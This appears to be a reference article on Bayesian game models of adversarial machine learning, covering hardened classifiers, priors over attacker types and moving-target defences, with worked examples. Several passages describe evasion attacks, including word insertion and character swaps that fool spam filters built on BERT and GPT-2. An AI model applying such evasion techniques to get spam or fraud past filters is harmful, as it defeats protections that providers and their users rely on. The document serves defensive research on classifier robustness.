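# Bayesian uncertainty over attacker types in adversarial learning games

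## Classifiers under attack, and what an attacker type is

Adversarial learning is the study of machine learning when people alter data to make a trained system fail. Most of the work concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, or fraudulent and legitimate card payments. Since 2004, researchers have often modelled the contest between the person running the classifier (the defender) and the person trying to get past it (the attacker) as a mathematical game. In the simpler models, the defender knows what the attacker wants and can do. In Bayesian models, the defender instead has a list of possible attacker types, with a probability for each. Here p denotes the type distribution, meaning the true probabilities of the types, and p̂ denotes the prior, the defender's estimate of those probabilities before seeing the attack.

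### Evasion and hardening

An evasion attack changes an input to a classifier already in use. Poisoning, which corrupts the data a classifier learns from, is a separate problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) trained a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores a message by combining the evidence of its separate words, on a public collection of emails. They then added one "good word", common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, to spam messages. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%. That last figure had a standard deviation of 25 points across repeated trials, so the damage from one word is less predictable than the average suggests. Errors on legitimate mail stayed the same because the spammer doesn't alter it.

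Newer filters have the same weakness. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, review earlier attacks, one of which cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy on the Enron email collection from 99% to 40% by changing single characters. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, attacked a simple classifier of their own to find suitable words, then added those words to spam aimed at filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2. Those filters were also susceptible, so a spammer may not need access to the filter's inner workings.

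The standard defence is hardening, or adversarial training. The defender generates attacked examples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them along with the clean ones. Each hardened classifier therefore has a strength, which is the strength of the attacks in its training data. For example, one classifier might be trained on messages with one replaced character and another on messages with two.

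If hardening a classifier had no drawbacks, the defender would harden it against the strongest attack it could think of, and it would hardly matter which attackers are out there. Hardening sometimes doesn't reduce accuracy. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, hardened a classifier of Yelp reviews at two strengths. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 93.9% before hardening, and 94.3% and 94.0% after. The hardening still cost money, because it required 200,000 attacked examples for each strength and the computing time to train on them.

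Hardening an image classifier usually lowers its accuracy as well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image models with ordinary models of matching design. The average loss in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image set and the attack. About half of the comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one; with exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the average loss was 3.5 points for models hardened against a weaker kind of attack and 7.6 for those hardened against a stronger kind.

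*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper on more efficient hardening, cites two earlier explanations for why hardening lowers clean performance. For some kinds of data, robustness and clean performance conflict inherently. Ordinary classifiers also rely on features that predict well but that a small change can upset, and a robust classifier has to do without some of them. Better methods reduce the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests systems that recognise a location from a photograph. After three rounds of training, plain hardening had lowered one system's clean performance by 9.5 points, while the paper's own method had lowered it by 2.2. Plain hardening did reach higher robustness in the end, but with roughly three times the loss in clean performance.

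Bunzel likens a 2-point loss to an insurance premium that a business might accept, and thinks a 10-point loss could make a model unusable. The field turned to game theory because whether any such loss is worth accepting depends on who is attacking, and the attacker in turn responds to the defence.

### The game between defender and attacker

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player gains or loses from every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan for choosing an action. In a mixed strategy, the player picks an action at random with set probabilities.

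The following example uses invented numbers, and its calculations were made for this reference. An email provider chooses between a plain filter and a hardened one, and a spammer chooses whether to alter the spam. The table gives the provider's loss, which is the number of spam messages delivered per day, in thousands, plus 2 if the provider uses the hardened filter. The added 2 accounts for training the hardened filter and for its extra mistakes on legitimate mail.

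| Provider's cost | Spam unaltered | Spam altered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 1 | 6 |
| Hardened filter | 3 | 4 |

The spammer earns 1 for every thousand messages delivered and pays a cost c to alter them.

A player's **best response** is the action that gives them the best outcome, given what the other player does. If the spammer alters the spam, the provider's best response is the hardened filter (4 against 6). If the spammer leaves it unaltered, the provider's best response is the plain filter (1 against 3).

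A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. If altering spam costs the spammer 7, the spammer never gains by doing so, whichever filter the provider uses. In equilibrium, the provider therefore uses the plain filter, the spammer sends unaltered spam, and the provider's cost is 1.

In a **Stackelberg game**, the defender commits to a strategy, anticipating the attacker's response, and the attacker observes that strategy and best-responds. When c = 2, the spammer would alter the spam against the plain filter but not against the hardened one. If both move at once, they play mixed strategies and the provider's average loss is 3.5. If the provider instead commits openly to the hardened filter, the spammer doesn't alter the spam and the provider's loss falls to 3.

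A game is **zero-sum** when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A **minimax strategy** has the least bad worst case, and it is the right choice in a zero-sum game because the opponent is trying to cause the worst case. In the table, the worst case is a loss of 6 for the plain filter and 4 for the hardened one, so the minimax choice is the hardened filter. But against the spammer for whom altering costs 7, the provider then loses 3 when it could have lost only 1.

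Critics of minimax usually object to that waste. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer pointed out that a spammer wants revenue while a filter's owner wants few errors, and that these aims conflict but are not exact negatives of each other. Minimax is too pessimistic against an opponent who merely pursues their own interest. They also noted that when the defender has no information about the opponent's goals, minimax still guarantees the lowest upper bound on the defender's loss.

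### Prediction games with complete information

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the fullest treatment of this kind of conflict with known payoffs. The learner picks the parameters of a filter and, at the same time, a "data generator" picks a transformation of the messages. The learner tries to minimize the weighted sum of its errors on the transformed messages, plus a penalty that keeps the filter simple. The data generator tries to minimize a weighted loss that depends on how the filter labels each message, plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the original and altered messages, since a heavily rewritten advertisement may no longer sell anything.

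Brückner and colleagues list what has to hold before it is rational to play the Nash equilibrium of this game:

- both players move simultaneously;
- both know both cost functions and all the available actions;
- both seek their own lowest cost;
- the equilibrium is unique.

Uniqueness matters because two players who aim at different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. The 2009 paper included a theorem giving conditions for uniqueness, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The 2012 paper gives corrected conditions on the losses, penalties and weights.

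The assumption that the learner and spammer move simultaneously is doubtful whenever the spammer can send test messages and see what gets through. For that case, *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the learner commit to a filter first and the spammer respond with full knowledge of it. Assuming full knowledge is cautious, since providers do not publish their filters.

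Bayesian games relax the assumption that the learner knows the cost functions. In the 2012 model, the data generator is a single "amalgamated player" who represents all senders, honest and abusive, and the learner knows this player's costs exactly. A real provider faces many different senders and cannot observe their costs directly.

### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described a difficulty for game theory when players don't know each other's payoffs. My choice depends on what I believe your payoffs to be. It also depends on what I think you believe about mine, because that affects what you will do, and on what I think you think I believe about yours, and so on. A theory would have to specify beliefs at every level.

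Harsanyi's solution was to replace the game with one that has an extra move at the start. Before anyone acts, chance draws a type for each player from a probability distribution. The type settles everything private about the player, including their payoffs and what they know about others. Each player learns only their own type, but all of them know the distribution. Not knowing another player's payoffs then becomes not having seen which type chance gave them, which game theorists already knew how to handle, much as they handled hidden cards. Harsanyi also offered a more natural picture in which the players come at random from populations with a known mix of types. That picture is close to literal for a spam filter, because the next attack comes from somebody in a population of spammers.

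The solution of such a game is a **Bayesian Nash equilibrium**: a strategy for each player, specifying an action (or a mixture) for every type, such that no player gains by deviating alone given their beliefs about types. When only the attacker has private information, two conditions express this. Let d be the defender's strategy and aᵢ the strategy of attacker type i. Let U be the defender's payoff and Vᵢ the payoff of type i. Then

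Σᵢ pᵢ U(d, aᵢ, i) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ U(d′, aᵢ, i) for every alternative d′, and

Vᵢ(d, aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(d, a′) for every type i and every alternative a′.

The defender maximizes its average payoff over the attacker types, and each type maximizes its own payoff. The type probabilities appear only in the defender's average, as weights.

In the spam example, suppose that altering spam lowers the payoff by 7 for some spammers and by 0.5 for others, who have better tools. The first group never alters its spam and the second always does. If the provider assigns probability q to the well-equipped spammers, its expected loss is 1 + 5q with the plain filter and 3 + q with the hardened one, so the plain filter is better when q is below one half. At q = 0.2, the expected loss is 2 with the plain filter and 3.2 with the hardened filter, which is the minimax choice. A prior can therefore reduce the expected loss, but a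 wrong prior can increase it. A provider that believes q is 0.2 when it is really 0.8 keeps the plain filter and has an expected loss of 5, when the hardened filter would have reduced it to 3.8. Minimax avoids this error because it needs no estimate of q.

The first condition above uses p, the true distribution, where a real defender would have to use p̂. Harsanyi removes this difference by assuming a **common prior**. Both players hold the same prior and know that they do, and his lottery draws types from that same distribution. The players' beliefs can then differ only because of what each has learned about their own type. For spam, this means that the spammer knows how likely the provider thinks each type of spammer is. Rios Insua and colleagues object that this is a lot to assume when attackers hide their goals. How much the assumption matters depends on the order of moves. In a simultaneous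 game, the spammer needs the prior to predict the provider's choice, but a spammer who observes the provider's strategy before acting can respond without knowing the prior.

### Three things a type can describe

Different models put different facts into the type.

**Perturbation strength** is how much the attacker changes an input. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, the types are clean text and text with one, two or three replaced characters. Strength can define a type even though it looks more like an action than a payoff, because Harsanyi had shown that ignorance about an opponent's available actions reduces to ignorance about payoffs. An action a player cannot take is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. In this model, the attacker also selects the strength to suit its own payoff, so strength is both type and move. Such attackers may change strength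 when the defender changes classifier, and a prior formed under the old classifier would then be out of date.

**The attacker's gain from success** is what an undetected attack is worth to the attacker. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) give each type its own gain from an undetected attack and its own loss from a detected one. A skilled fraudster does more harm with a stolen account than a clumsy fraudster does, so in their model a defender who is uncertain about the attacker's type is also uncertain about its own losses.

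**The cost of manipulation** is what it takes to change an input, like the 7 and the 0.5 in the spam example. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study a learner who must commit to a single classifier without knowing this cost. The learner has a set of possible costs and minimises the worst case over that set, without assigning probabilities to them. This shows that a learner can consider several attacker types without having a prior over them.

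A defender may be able to work out the perturbation strength from an attacked message, at least if the original later becomes available. The attacker's gains and costs can't be observed this way, so the defender has to infer them from what attackers choose to do.

### How many attacks, and from whom

Roussillon and Loiseau's model separates two probabilities that are easy to confuse: the share of inputs that are attacks, and the distribution over types among the attackers. The share of attacks sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, because the defender's payoff weights the attacker's gain by that share and the loss from false alarms by the share of legitimate inputs. The type distribution then determines which attacker's gains count most.

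Dasgupta and colleagues merge the share of attacks and the mix of attacker types into one distribution by treating clean input as one more type. Suppose 10% of 1,000 messages are attacks, and 80% of the attacks are weak and 20% strong. That makes 900 clean messages, 80 weak attacks and 20 strong ones, so the merged distribution is 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 (a calculation made for this reference). Merging is valid, but a single change in the merged numbers can mean two things. If the 0.02 doubles, there may be twice as much spam from the same spammers, or the same amount of spam from better-equipped ones. A provider can estimate the share of spam by labelling a sample of its mail, but the mix of spammers is harder to estimate.

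The older classification games had only the first of these numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses a single probability, the chance that the sender is an attacker, and treats the attacker's payoffs as known. It remarks that the game "would differ significantly" with two or more types of strategic attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau studied that case five years later.

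### From known payoffs to a prior

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, had already replaced complete information with a prior that the learner holds over the parameters of the adversary's goal. They also moved from sorting messages into classes to regression, the prediction of a number. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, motivate the prior by remarking that a security provider can hardly know an attacker's exact profit. In their version, the learner doesn't know the weights in the data generator's cost function, which Brückner and colleagues had treated as known in the 2012 prediction game. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of weights, the Bayesian equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so the older game is a special case.

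Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender's equilibrium strategy is still a minimax one in their game, where each type's gain is the defender's loss. The strategy guards against the worst thing each type could do, but it averages over the types with the prior as weights. The defender therefore needs a p̂ for which type the attacker is, but not for what each type will do.

In Großhans and colleagues' model, p̂ is an input that expresses whatever the learner knows about the adversary's goal. Dasgupta and colleagues adapted the 2013 model to a choice among several hardened classifiers. They note that their learner cannot compute its strategy without a value for p, so they have it estimate one by playing against a simulated attacker.

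## Choosing among classifiers hardened to different attack strengths

In most adversarial prediction games, the defender adjusts the parameters of a single classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues thought this impractical for deep networks, which have too many parameters to readjust in every round. In their 2020 model, the defender trains several classifiers in advance, hardens them to different perturbation strengths, and then decides which one to use. They also wanted to avoid using a heavily hardened classifier unnecessarily, since it takes more resources to produce and a plain one might do just as well on clean text. The best choice depends on how often each kind of text arrives, which the type distribution describes.

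### The defender's expected utility

The attacker types are θ₀ (clean text), θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, where the number is how many characters the attacker replaces. The defender's actions are L₀, the plain classifier, and L₁ and L₂, which are hardened at strengths 1 and 2. A strategy s gives each classifier a probability of use, and its expected utility is

EU(s) = Σᵢ p(θᵢ) Σⱼ s(Lⱼ) [ P(Lⱼ correct | θᵢ) · v(Lⱼ, θᵢ) − cⱼ ]

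P(Lⱼ correct | θᵢ) is the probability that classifier Lⱼ labels a text of type θᵢ correctly. The value of a correct label, v(Lⱼ, θᵢ), can differ between types, since a defender may care more about strongly altered texts than about ordinary ones. The defender incurs the cost of using the classifier, cⱼ, whether the label is right or wrong. The inner sum averages over the classifiers the defender might use, and the outer sum averages over the types. In practice, the defender uses p̂ in place of p.

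The utility of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the utilities of the classifiers in it, so it can't exceed the utility of the best one. Against a fixed type distribution, the defender therefore loses nothing by always using the best classifier.

Dasgupta and colleagues justify having several classifiers with Wolpert's theorem that no one classifier is best at every task. But they also assume that each classifier is at least as likely to label any query correctly as the next less hardened one. If that holds, and a correct label is worth the same whichever classifier produces it, the most hardened classifier is at least as good as the others against every attacker type. The only reason to use another would then be that the most hardened one requires more resources.

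### Accuracy and selection on Yelp reviews

The experiment was small by current standards. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a character-level convolutional network, a design from 2015, to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. They trained it on 560,000 clean reviews to get L₀, then hardened it separately at strengths 1 and 2, with 200,000 attacked reviews each, to get L₁ and L₂. The attack replaces the character that most influences the classifier's output with the least influential one. Repeating this step gives higher strengths. They tested the classifiers on 50,000 attacked reviews of each strength, including strength 3, which they had not used in training.

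| Test data | L₀ (plain) | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9392 | 0.9426 | 0.9400 |
| Strength 1 | 0.8684 | 0.8800 | 0.8782 |
| Strength 2 | 0.7706 | 0.7922 | 0.8152 |
| Strength 3 | 0.6814 | 0.7056 | 0.7502 |

L₀ is the least accurate in every row. L₂ is clearly best at strengths 2 and 3, and trails L₁ by 0.26 points on clean text and 0.18 points at strength 1. Those two gaps may be noise, since their standard errors are about 0.17 and 0.21 points if the test runs are treated as independent (calculated for this reference).

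The next experiment tested which classifiers the defender would select. Dasgupta and colleagues set up four type distributions, each with 98% of the queries of one type, and the defender learned p̂ by playing against a simulated attacker. They tried two rules for choosing actions. One takes the best response to the current belief. The other adds a bonus for actions the defender has tried less often, so that it keeps exploring.

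| Main query type | Rule | Use of L₀ | Use of L₁ | Use of L₂ | Accuracy of the mix | Accuracy of L₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Best response | 57.6% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 0.9302 | 0.9400 |
| Clean | With bonus | 43.8% | 29.5% | 26.8% | 0.9321 | 0.9400 |
| Strength 1 | Best response | 33.9% | 47.0% | 19.1% | 0.8670 | 0.8782 |
| Strength 1 | With bonus | 39.7% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.8716 | 0.8782 |
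| Strength 2 | Best response | 29.5% | 27.7% | 42.9% | 0.8080 | 0.8152 |
| Strength 2 | With bonus | 24.1% | 25.0% | 50.9% | 0.8062 | 0.8152 |
| Strength 3 | Best response | 31.5% | 32.4% | 36.0% | 0.7090 | 0.7502 |
| Strength 3 | With bonus | 39.8% | 20.4% | 39.8% | 0.7222 | 0.7502 |

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the defender learns to match the classifier to the attack. With the best-response rule, the defender does use the matching classifier more than the other two for clean text and for attack strengths 1 and 2. With the exploration bonus, however, it uses L₁, the matching classifier for strength 1, the least of the three at that strength.

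At strength 3, the defender used the three classifiers almost evenly under the best-response rule. The paper's explanation is that none of them had trained on strength 3. That doesn't seem sufficient, because L₂ was still more accurate than L₁ by 4.5 points and L₀ by 6.9. Unless L₂ required far more resources to use, a defender who knew the type distribution would have used it for every query.

In all eight rows, the mix was less accurate than L₂ alone, by between 0.7 and 4.1 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because 2% of the queries in each run were of other types. But at strength 3 those queries were easier, so they can't explain why the mix reached at most 0.7222 when L₂ alone reached 0.7502. Dasgupta and colleagues call the accuracies comparable and report a higher utility for the mix, because L₀ and L₁ cost less to use than L₂. They list the settings of the search but give no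 figures for v or c, so a reader cannot check the costs that produce the reported gain.

### When the hardened classifier is worth its cost

The following example, calculated for this reference, puts invented costs on the measured accuracies. Suppose there are only two types, clean text and strength 3, and let q be the share of strength-3 text. A correct label is worth 1. Using L₀ costs nothing, L₁ costs 0.01 and L₂ costs 0.02. The expected utilities are

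EU(L₀) = 0.9392(1 − q) + 0.6814q = 0.9392 − 0.2578q

EU(L₁) = 0.9426(1 − q) + 0.7056q − 0.01 = 0.9326 − 0.2370q

EU(L₂) = 0.9400(1 − q) + 0.7502q − 0.02 = 0.9200 − 0.1898q

L₂ is better than L₀ when 0.9200 − 0.1898q > 0.9392 − 0.2578q. Collecting terms gives 0.0680q > 0.0192, so q must exceed about 28%.

L₁ is never the best choice, because it is better than L₀ only when 0.0208q > 0.0066 (q above 31.7%) and better than L₂ only when 0.0472q < 0.0126 (q below 26.7%). At the 28% threshold, its utility is 0.8657, slightly below the 0.8664 of the other two.

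The defender in this example doesn't need a precise prior. Any p̂ on the correct side of 28% leads to the correct choice, but one on the wrong side increases the defender's expected loss.

The threshold depends heavily on the invented costs. If L₂ has cost c₂ and L₀ has none, L₂ is better than L₀ when q > (c₂ − 0.0008)/0.0680. A cost of 0.01 puts the threshold at 13.5%, and a cost of 0.04 puts it at 57.6%. If c₂ is above 0.0688, L₂ is worse than L₀ even when every text is attacked, and if c₂ is below 0.0008, L₂ is better even when none are. The exclusion of L₁ also depends on the costs. If the costs of both hardened classifiers are halved, L₁ is the best choice when between about 8% and 16% of texts are attacked.

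### Where the prior makes a difference

The prior affects the choice only if no classifier is best against every type once costs are counted. In the Yelp experiment, L₂ is very nearly the best against every type on accuracy alone, so whether the prior matters there depends largely on whether a difference in cost is realistic.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) separates costs the defender pays once, such as training, from costs that recur with every input. A plain network and its hardened versions have the same architecture, so L₀, L₁ and L₂ cost about the same to run. In the model, the defender has already trained all three, so there is little reason to charge more each time L₂ handles a message.

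The cost of hardening matters to a defender who is still deciding whether to train L₂, but that cost is spread over every message L₂ classifies. Suppose hardening costs as much as 10,000 correct labels are worth, and 10% of messages are strength-3 attacks. L₂ gains 0.0076 per message over L₀, so it recovers its cost after about 1.3 million messages (a calculation made for this reference). A large email provider would classify that many messages quickly, but a small website might never reach that number.

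Samsinger and colleagues give a general formula for the share of attacked inputs above which the hardened model is the better choice:

threshold = (Δacc − Δμ) / (Δacc + Δrob)

Δacc is how much more accurate the plain model is on clean inputs, and Δrob is how much more accurate the hardened model is on attacked ones. Δμ is the plain model's running cost minus the hardened model's, with the difference divided by the sum of the reward for a correct label and the penalty for a wrong one. In the example above, Δacc is −0.0008, Δrob is 0.0688 and Δμ is −0.02, which gives the same 28%. If the running costs are equal, Δμ is zero and the threshold becomes slightly negative, so the hardened classifier is better at every share of attacks and the defender needs no prior to choose between L₀ and L₂.

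Hardening an image classifier usually lowers its clean accuracy noticeably, so the prior matters even without assumed running costs. Samsinger and colleagues give a CIFAR-10 example in which hardening lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. If mistakes on clean and attacked images are equally bad, the plain model is better when fewer than about 17% of images are attacked. They also compare a plain model with four versions hardened by a method that needs less computation. The plain model is best when fewer than about 10% of images are attacked, one hardened version is best between 10% and 30%, and another is best above 30%. The remaining two are never best, like L₁ in the Yelp example, so a defender could discard them without knowing anything about the attackers.

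They advise against defending a classifier at all when the largest share of inputs an attacker could alter is below the threshold. They think this share may be as low as 1% in practice, in which case the plain model would be the right choice in both of their examples. The advice depends on weighing all errors equally. A bank that loses far more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm would have a lower threshold.

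Defences can vary more when they are built for different methods of attack than when they are built for different strengths. In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tested defences for network intrusion detection systems and found that none was best against all nine attacks they tried. They therefore trained a second model that examines each input and picks a defence for it. Dasgupta and colleagues' defender needs p̂ because it picks a classifier based on its beliefs about the whole stream of queries, whereas Chen and colleagues' selector needs each input to reveal enough about the attack behind it.

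### Types that are given and types that are chosen

Because chance draws the types in Harsanyi's games, nothing the defender does can change the type distribution. In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, the attacker observes the defender's strategy and then selects a perturbation strength. The paper describes this step in two ways. In one place, the attacker draws the strength at random from p. In another, it picks the strength that maximises its own utility,

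U_A(s, θᵢ) = Σⱼ s(Lⱼ) [ P(Lⱼ wrong | θᵢ) · v_A(Lⱼ, θᵢ) − c(θᵢ) ]

where v_A is what the attacker gains from an error and c(θᵢ) is its cost of altering text at strength i. An earlier position paper has the same ambiguity. Dasgupta and Collins (2017), in *Towards a Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Game Model for Robustness Against Adversarial Learning*, complained that defenders in existing models had simply guessed the type distribution, and that a poor guess leads to the wrong action. Yet their attacker also chooses a "suitable type" after seeing the classifier, and in that case there is no fixed distribution for the defender to estimate.

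The choice of defence depends on whether the attack strength is a random draw or the attacker's choice. If it is a random draw, p describes the population of senders, and the defender can compare its estimate p̂ with a threshold like the 28% above. If the attacker chooses the strength, the mix of attacks depends on the defender's strategy, so the defender needs to know what the mix would become under each strategy it might adopt, which a single p̂ doesn't provide.

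The Yelp accuracies also illustrate this, in a calculation made for this reference and again using invented payoffs. Suppose one sender chooses between clean and strength-3 text, gains 1 from every error, and loses k by altering a text. Altering the text raises the error rate by 0.2578 against L₀ and by 0.1898 against L₂. Whichever of the two classifiers the defender uses, the sender attacks if k is below 0.1898 and doesn't if k is above 0.2578, so in both cases its behaviour is as fixed as a type in Harsanyi's sense.

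At k = 0.22, the sender attacks L₀ but not L₂. A defender using L₂ would see no attacks, might conclude that q is near zero, and would switch to L₀ to avoid the 0.02 penalty. The attacks would then resume, and the defender's utility would fall from 0.92 to 0.68. The estimate of q was accurate while the defender used L₂, but it could not be used to predict what the sender would do against L₀.

If both players move at once, the only equilibrium is mixed. The sender attacks 28% of the time, and the defender uses L₀ for 44% of texts and L₂ for the rest. In the earlier example, 28% was a threshold for the defender's belief. Here it is the attack rate that leaves the defender indifferent between L₀ and L₂, so it depends only on the defender's payoffs. The defender's utility in this equilibrium is 0.866, but it can get 0.92 by openly committing to L₂, which deters the attack. To do this, the defender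 needs to know the sender's cost k, and past attack frequencies are a poor guide to it.

Samsinger and colleagues find the same kind of mixed equilibrium in their game but doubt that it matters much in practice, partly because it is unstable. A small change by either side makes an all-or-nothing response best for the other. They also expect attacks to cost very little compared with what a success brings in. A rational attacker would then alter every input it controls, whatever the defence, and the defender would again face a fixed share of altered inputs. The assumption of low costs seems plausible for attacks that need only computing time, but less so for spam, where heavy rewriting may ruin the advertisement.

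Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by adapting to the defender. They ran nine attacks on 181 image models. The attacker cannot see the defender's model, so it alters an image to fool a substitute model of its own, hoping the image will also fool the defender's. It chooses whether the substitute is plain or hardened. On average, attacks worked better when this choice matched the defender's.

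For one strong attack on the ImageNet collection, the error rates were as follows.

| Attacker's substitute | Defender uses a plain model | Defender uses a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If attackers always used a plain substitute, as most earlier evaluations of such attacks had assumed, the defender would always choose the hardened model and have an error rate of 30.01%. An attacker who knows this will switch to a hardened substitute, which raises the error rate to 36.41%. Against that substitute, the plain model does slightly better, with an error rate of 34.84%. In equilibrium, the defender uses the plain model 21.5% of the time and has an error rate of 36.07%.

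Randomising therefore lowers the defender's error rate by only about a third of a percentage point compared with always using the hardened model. When the attacker can also choose among all nine attacks, the defender uses the plain model 11.73% of the time and lowers its error rate by 0.18 points. On CIFAR-10, always using the hardened model is best. Accounting for the attacker's reaction greatly changes the error rate the defender should expect, but has little effect on which model it should mostly use. Every image in this game is attacked, so a defender who also handles clean images would have more reason to use the plain model.

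### Separating the type from the attack

A model can avoid the ambiguity by treating the attack as an action and the type as something the sender cannot choose. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) does this with two types of user. A legitimate user submits ordinary images. An adversary, who occurs with probability α, picks whichever attack works best against the defender's strategy. The defender commits to a probability of using each of several networks, so this is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Security engineers call such a system a moving-target defence because an attacker preparing an input doesn't know which network will receive it.

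With three ordinary networks for recognising handwritten digits and α = 1, the best mix misclassified 70% of attacked images, compared with 76% for an equal mix and 88.4% for the best single network. Sengupta and colleagues warn that switching equally among networks can be worse than using one good network, and this happens with their payoffs for hardened versions of the three networks. The most effective attack fools the equal mix 23.3% of the time, the most robust single network 20% of the time, and the best mix about 16% (calculated for this reference). The results for that attack come from only 20 images, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

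In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) adapted the design to devices such as cameras and phones, which can run only small models. They trained six small image classifiers to imitate a large hardened one, but also to differ from each other so that the same altered image would be less likely to fool them all. A central scheduler sends each incoming image to one of the six. The adversary's action is to choose one of five substitute models for preparing its images.

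At α = 0, the scheduler always uses the model with the highest clean accuracy, 68.93%. At α = 1, it chooses among the six models with probabilities 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.31. Under Qian and colleagues' payoffs for one standard attack, this mix keeps accuracy at 40.6% or higher whichever substitute the adversary uses, while the best single model's accuracy could fall to 31.1% (both figures calculated for this reference). Qian and colleagues report that their system is about 15% more accurate than any single model at every value of α, but that can't be right at α = 0, where the system uses only one model.

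Mixing has a purpose here that it lacked against the fixed type distributions in the Yelp experiment, because the adversary responds to the defender's strategy. Each of the six models is weak against some substitute, so if the defender relied on one model, the adversary would know which substitute to use. The prior still matters because α determines how much clean accuracy the defender should give up for this protection. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the scheduler had the true value of α, but an operator would have to estimate it. Both moving-target designs put all adversaries into one type whose payoff is its attack success rate, so a successful attack is worth the same to every adversary.

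## Detecting attackers whose gains are unknown

Dasgupta and colleagues' defender picks from three ready-made classifiers, and the moving-target designs assume that a successful attack is worth the same to every adversary. Roussillon and Loiseau's 2021 game lets the defender use any classifier, meaning any rule that flags some inputs as attacks and lets the others through, and its attacker types differ in how much they gain. But it also assumes that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

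### Gains, losses and false alarms

An input v is a description of what the defender has to judge, such as the word counts of an email or the amount of a card payment. A share pₐ of all inputs are attacks. The rest come from ordinary users, who produce input v with a fixed probability P₀(v) regardless of the classifier. Each attacker has a type i, which occurs with probability pᵢ among the attackers, and sends the input that benefits it most. The game has a common prior, so the defender's p̂ equals p and pᵢ denotes both.

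Three functions of the input set the payoffs:

- uᵢ(v) is what an attacker of type i gains, and the defender loses, when attack v gets through.
- dᵢ(v) is what the attacker loses, and the defender gains, when the defender flags v.
- C(v) is the false-alarm cost, which the defender pays when it flags v and the sender was an ordinary user.

Letting an ordinary user's input through costs nothing.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* presents the less flexible, one-type model on which Roussillon and Loiseau build. In that model, a detected attacker keeps the reward from the attack but pays a fixed penalty. This fits a malicious app that has already made money by the time the app store removes it, but not a card payment that the bank blocks, because the fraudster then gets nothing. Separate functions for detected and undetected attacks can describe both cases.

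### Detection probabilities in place of classifiers

A classifier makes a yes-or-no decision about every possible input, so n possible inputs allow 2ⁿ classifiers. Nineteen yes-or-no features give 524,288 possible inputs, and the number of classifiers has more than 150,000 digits. No defender could search for the best mixed strategy by assigning a probability to each classifier.

It doesn't have to, because the payoffs depend only on how often the defender flags an input and not on which classifier does the flagging. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore describe the defender's strategy by a detection probability π(v) for each input. If type i sends v, its expected gain is

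uᵢ(v) − π(v) [uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)]

since detection takes away the gain uᵢ and adds the loss dᵢ.

The defender can turn any set of detection probabilities back into classifiers with a random threshold. It draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose detection probability is at least t. With three inputs whose detection probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it flags all three if t is below 0.2, the last two if t is between 0.2 and 0.5, only the last if t is between 0.5 and 0.9, and none if t is higher. Each input is therefore flagged with its intended probability. This uses four of the eight possible classifiers. With n inputs, it uses at most n + 1.

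### The least detection that enforces a cap

Suppose the defender wants to hold type i to an expected gain of at most Gᵢ, whatever input it sends. Rearranging the expression for the expected gain shows how much detection that takes:

π(v) ≥ [uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)]

If the attacker gains 100 from an undetected attack and loses 50 when detected, and the cap on the attacker's expected gain is 40, the defender has to flag the input with probability 60/150, or 0.4. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40.

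Each type has its own cap, and the defender doesn't know which type it faces, so it needs the highest of these probabilities. Flagging more often than that would only add false alarms. The least detection that enforces all the caps is therefore

π_G(v) = max{ 0, maxᵢ [uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)] }

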